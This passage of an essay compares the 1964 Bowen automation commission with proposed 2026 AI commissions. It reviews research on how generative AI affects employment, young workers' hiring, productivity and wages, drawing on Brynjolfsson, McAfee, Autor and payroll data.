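| | Bowen commission | Economy of the Future Commission (proposed) | AEI–Urban commission |
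|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The president, with Senate approval | Party leaders in Congress | The private organizers |
| Members | 14 private citizens | 10 voting members, including four from Congress, plus four deputy secretaries without a vote | Two co-chairs and 20 commissioners |
| Timetable | Report 18 months after the law passed | Interim report after 7 months, final report after 13 | Policy "playbooks" along the way, final report in 2027 |
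| Outlook | 10 years | 5 and 10 years | A range of scenarios |

The 1964 law kept serving officials off the commission and reserved seats for labor and management, and the 2026 bill would do neither. The bill would put sitting legislators on the commission, which might make it easier to turn recommendations into law. It would also require one co-chair from each party and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the commission's work, a rule that might have kept Thomas Watson of IBM off the Bowen commission. The private commission has one union president among its 20 commissioners, Claude Cummings Jr. of the Communications Workers of America. Joseph Beirne held the same office when he served under Bowen.

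The proposed commission would have $5.25 million and the power to issue subpoenas. In its first seven months, it would have to estimate how AI will change employment in each of about 1,000 industries, the most detailed level of the official classification, and state how confident it is in the estimates. The Bowen commission published projections for only a few dozen industries, and even its projection of the national total was wrong because of a recession. Any count of jobs lost or gained "due to" AI would face the same difficulty of separating the effects of technology from those of the business cycle.

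The bill also lists taxes, unemployment insurance, training, education and the social safety net among the subjects for recommendations. It does not list the management of total demand, which the Bowen commissioners considered most important, although the bill's general mandate is broad enough to include it.

These bodies resemble the Bowen commission, set up in 1964, but may not have been modeled on it. The Bowen commission does not appear in the text of the bill, the House sponsors' statements to MeriTalk or the private commission's announcement of its members.

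### The problem of delay

Politicians can appoint a commission to avoid making a decision. According to the abstract of the *Heineman Commission Proposal*, that commission's report came about partly because the Johnson administration wanted to postpone action until after the 1968 election. Commissions can also arrive late without anyone intending it. Leontief noted that the economy was already booming when Congress created the Bowen commission, and by the time its members finished, the high unemployment they had set out to explain was disappearing. *Old Playbooks, New Disruption*, a short article from the nonprofit Fathom, warns that governments will have to decide what to do about AI and work before the effects are clear, and that time may be running out.

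Bowen answered that the questions would remain urgent for many years, whatever happened to unemployment. The recession of the 1970s proved him right. Acting on the first alarming forecast is also risky. Fathom notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI called in May for a new social contract on the scale of the New Deal, then said within weeks that he no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse".

The 2026 designs address part of the problem by providing for advice before the final report, but they can do less about delays in Congress afterwards. The Bowen commissioners needed about a year to recommend a program of public jobs, and Congress took another five years to pass a temporary one.

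## Whether generative AI breaks the comparison

Immediately after describing the Bowen commission, Autor turned to a newer warning. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who studied digital technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had predicted in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that technological progress would leave some people behind, "perhaps even a lot of people". They thought there had never been a better time to have special skills or the right education, but never a worse time to have only "ordinary" skills, because computers and robots were acquiring ordinary skills so fast.

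The pair thought there was a good, though not airtight, case for the usual reassurance that the money people save on cheaper goods keeps total employment steady in the long run. They worried more about pay. If demand for a skill falls far enough, the wage at which everyone who has it could find work might be a dollar an hour. Few people would accept that, so most would stay unemployed even while the economy grew. They also worried about timing, because if a worker needs ten years to learn a new skill, machines may be able to do it by then.

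The commission had pictured employers hiring further back in the labor queue as demand rose. Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted that employers would always hire the workers at the back at a wage they could live on.

The book's index has no entry for Bowen or the commission. In their history of the debate, Brynjolfsson and McAfee go from the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 to a 1983 article by Wassily Leontief and a reassuring National Academy of Sciences report of 1987. They call the memorandum's signers "a commission of scientists and social theorists", which readers could easily mistake for the Bowen commission. They used the same three examples in a 2015 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Neither that essay nor their summary of an earlier book, *Race Against The Machine* (2012), mentions the Bowen commission.

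Brynjolfsson and McAfee's essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* credits Leontief's 1983 article with the comparison between workers and horses, but Leontief had already made it in 1966, in his review of the commission's report. Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the comparison against the argument from history. The number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads took over some of their work. Anyone who went by that record in 1900 would have had 60 years of evidence that horses were safe. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

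The pair's own reading of the job market has held up less well. In 2012 they noted that American companies had gone back to buying equipment after the recession of 2007–09 but were still hiring very little, and concluded that weak demand was "not the whole story". The commission had tested the same idea by watching unemployment as spending recovered. This time unemployment fell from 10 percent in October 2009 to 3.5 percent in late 2019, while companies kept installing computers. That suggests weak demand explained most of the slow hiring, although the recovery took ten years.

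### Judgment and common sense

In 2015 Autor thought machines would struggle with work that needs flexibility, judgment and common sense. He called the obstacle Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Programmers cannot write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. A child can recognize a chair, for example, but a rule that chairs must have backs excludes the chairs without one, and dropping that rule lets in small tables.

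Autor saw two ways around the problem. Engineers could simplify the surroundings, as they do on an assembly line, or they could use machine learning, in which a program works out the rules from many examples. He found the results of machine learning sometimes uncannily accurate but usually only so-so. He acknowledged that some researchers expected it to match or overtake people as computers improved. Generative AI came out of machine learning.

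Experts have often misjudged what machines could do. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving in traffic as an example of work computers could not take over. By 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee had ridden down a California highway in a self-driving Google car. Autor was less impressed and compared the car to a train on invisible tracks, because it depended on detailed maps and needed a human driver when it met an unexpected detour. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

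Progress in office work has been faster. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in March 2025 that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. These were mostly software tasks with checkable answers. In 2012 Brynjolfsson and McAfee called computers "lousy general problem solvers", a description that is hard to apply to these models.

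Work with checkable answers leaves out much of what Autor meant by judgment. In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI systems with industry professionals on economically valuable tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the systems did as well or better nearly half the time. But Patwardhan's team had chosen the tasks in advance, and in many jobs part of the work is figuring out what needs doing.

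For now, people are still needed to decide what is worth doing and to notice when the result is wrong. But checking may be a less secure job than it sounds. The five-step product from Kremer's O-ring model sells for $100 if every step goes right and for nothing otherwise. If machines do all five steps and each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, a person who catches and fixes every failure in one step adds about $8 to the product's average value. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the same person adds about $1. More reliable machines raise the value of a step that only people can do, but they eventually leave a checker with little to correct.

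### How quickly AI is spreading

The commission thought a major discovery might need 14 years to reach the market and perhaps another five to have much effect on the economy. Whether generative AI reached the market faster depends on which discovery the count starts from. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, about five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the transformer is a kind of neural network, and researchers were building those in the 1950s, more than 60 years before ChatGPT.

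People took up generative AI quickly. Close to half of American workers use AI, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In Edwin Mansfield's studies from the commission's period, half the firms in an industry took between one and 15 years to adopt an innovation, so AI is toward the fast end of that range.

The two measures are not very comparable. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user even if their employer has not changed how it operates. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves wrote in 2012 that computers benefit firms only when the firms also develop new business models, ways of organizing and skills, and they expected the digital revolution to take decades.

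If the commission's estimate of five years for the second stretch is about right, AI should start to have a large economic effect around the end of 2027, so the lack of one so far is not much reassurance.

The commission's ten-year outlook relied on important inventions being visible well in advance, which is harder to count on with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a finding that AI's scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. A forecaster in early 2023 who judged AI by what it could already do would have badly underestimated what it could do within two years.

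### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, and his coauthors released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2025 and updated it a year later. It is mainly a study of payroll records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The researchers followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly take on. They also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, which separate requests to take over a task from requests for help with it.

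Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

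The 19 percent gap does not mean that AI eliminated 19 percent of these jobs, because a graduate who would once have become a programmer but takes a less exposed job instead both lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, although it grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent among people aged 35 to 40. Other work has absorbed many of the young people who might have gone into exposed occupations, but apparently not all.

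Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they laid people off. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they use it more as an aid. The pattern also fits what Autor wrote about unspoken knowledge. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of experienced people.

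It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, acknowledges that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also depend more than before on how the researchers set them up. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

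The commission's idea of a labor queue offers another explanation. When hiring slows for any reason, employers can be choosier, and people without experience suffer first. This would explain why young workers did worse than older ones, but not why young workers' employment grew by 10 percent in the less exposed occupations. Weak demand could explain both only if it had mainly affected work that AI can do.

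Other studies have produced conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, reports that Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found employment rising in sectors more exposed to AI. It also reports that Tucker found hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT came out, although part of that trend may have started earlier. The timing also gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the fall, because few employers could have reorganized around a chatbot within weeks.

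Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, have instead looked at the whole workforce, tracking the occupational mix, or how workers are divided among different kinds of jobs. In an article for Brookings, they explained that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found no such decline in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they reported that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and began before AI was in wide use. They also found no relation between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. Kelly's *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and compared its effects to those of the early internet.

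These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of all jobs, and half of those jobs are in exposed occupations. If employment in that half fell by 11 percent, the country would lose less than half of 1 percent of its jobs, which would barely change the occupational mix. Both teams agree that there has been no general displacement so far, but they disagree about whether exposure to AI already affects who gets hired. The payroll study's title presents young workers as an early warning for everyone else, though the study leaves open whether the gap will grow, level off or close.

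### Output per hour

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising quickly. In American nonfarm businesses it has grown about 2 percent a year in recent years, compared with a trend of 2.5 percent outside farming between 1947 and 1965. By the commission's measure, technology is advancing a little more slowly than it did during the automation scare, and spending does not have to grow as fast to keep people in work.

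That is mildly reassuring about the present, but an average over several years would hardly show the effect of a technology that only recently came into wide use. Companies still learning to use a new technology often pay for it before they see much benefit.

Slow productivity growth does not rule out displacement. If a firm replaces an employee who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $48,000, one person loses a job but the firm saves only $2,000. Fast growth does not prove that workers are in trouble, since output per hour rose quickly in 1965 while unemployment fell. Productivity growth also doesn't measure how the gains are divided between workers and owners, which was Leontief's objection to the commission.

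### If machines did everything more cheaply

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee asked readers to imagine an endless supply of androids that can do everything a human worker can do, including build more androids. They are very cheap to buy and cost almost nothing to run. Output would soar, and prices would fall close to the cost of raw materials. Entrepreneurs would still start companies but would staff them with androids. The owners of androids, natural resources and other property would receive all the income, and people with only their labor to sell would find it worthless.

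The commission's remedy, more spending, would not help workers whom androids could replace. Spending creates jobs when firms need more people to produce more goods, but firms that use androids would get more androids instead. Brynjolfsson and McAfee made the same point about horses in their 2015 essay. Demand for transportation grew enormously in the twentieth century, but even infinite demand would have done little for horses once there were cars.

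The standard reply is comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo set out in 1817 and Mokyr and colleagues applied to computers. Even if machines are better at everything, total output is higher when they work where their lead is greatest and people do the rest. This holds as long as machine time is scarce, so that a machine doing one job has to leave another undone. It fails for the androids because their supply is unlimited.

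Real machines need chips, electricity and space, so the effect on people's pay depends largely on how easily manufacturers can make more machines. Suppose a machine that does a job as well as a person rents for $5 an hour. No employer will pay a person more than $5 an hour to do that job. If spending rises and manufacturers cannot keep up, the rent might climb to $20, and people could earn up to $20. If manufacturers can supply any number of machines at the old cost, the rent stays at $5. People willing to work for less than that might still find jobs, but higher spending would not raise their pay.

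Comparative advantage does not guarantee that pay will cover food and housing. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some tasks, but most of their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observed that the modern economy has no use for some things it once depended on, such as whale oil, even for free. Low wages would buy more if machines made most goods very cheap, but machines cannot make more land, so rents might not fall. If people turned down jobs that paid too little to live on, they would face the lasting technological unemployment that the commission thought good policy could prevent.

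Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the best reason to expect human work to survive was that people want some things from other people. They go to plays and ball games, return to a bar because they like the staff, and depend on coaches, teachers and therapists for encouragement. The work left for humans might still pay poorly. In one version of their thought experiment, androids can do everything except cook, and so many people want to be cooks that restaurants can fill every opening at much lower wages.

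That result assumes that people do not spend more on restaurant meals as the economy grows. If they instead always spent a tenth of their income on services from other people, and total income grew tenfold, that tenth would equal today's total income, and human workers as a group could be well paid. But most of the spending would have to come from the people who owned the machines, and they might not want that many cooks and coaches. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw a real possibility that there would not be enough of this work for everyone.
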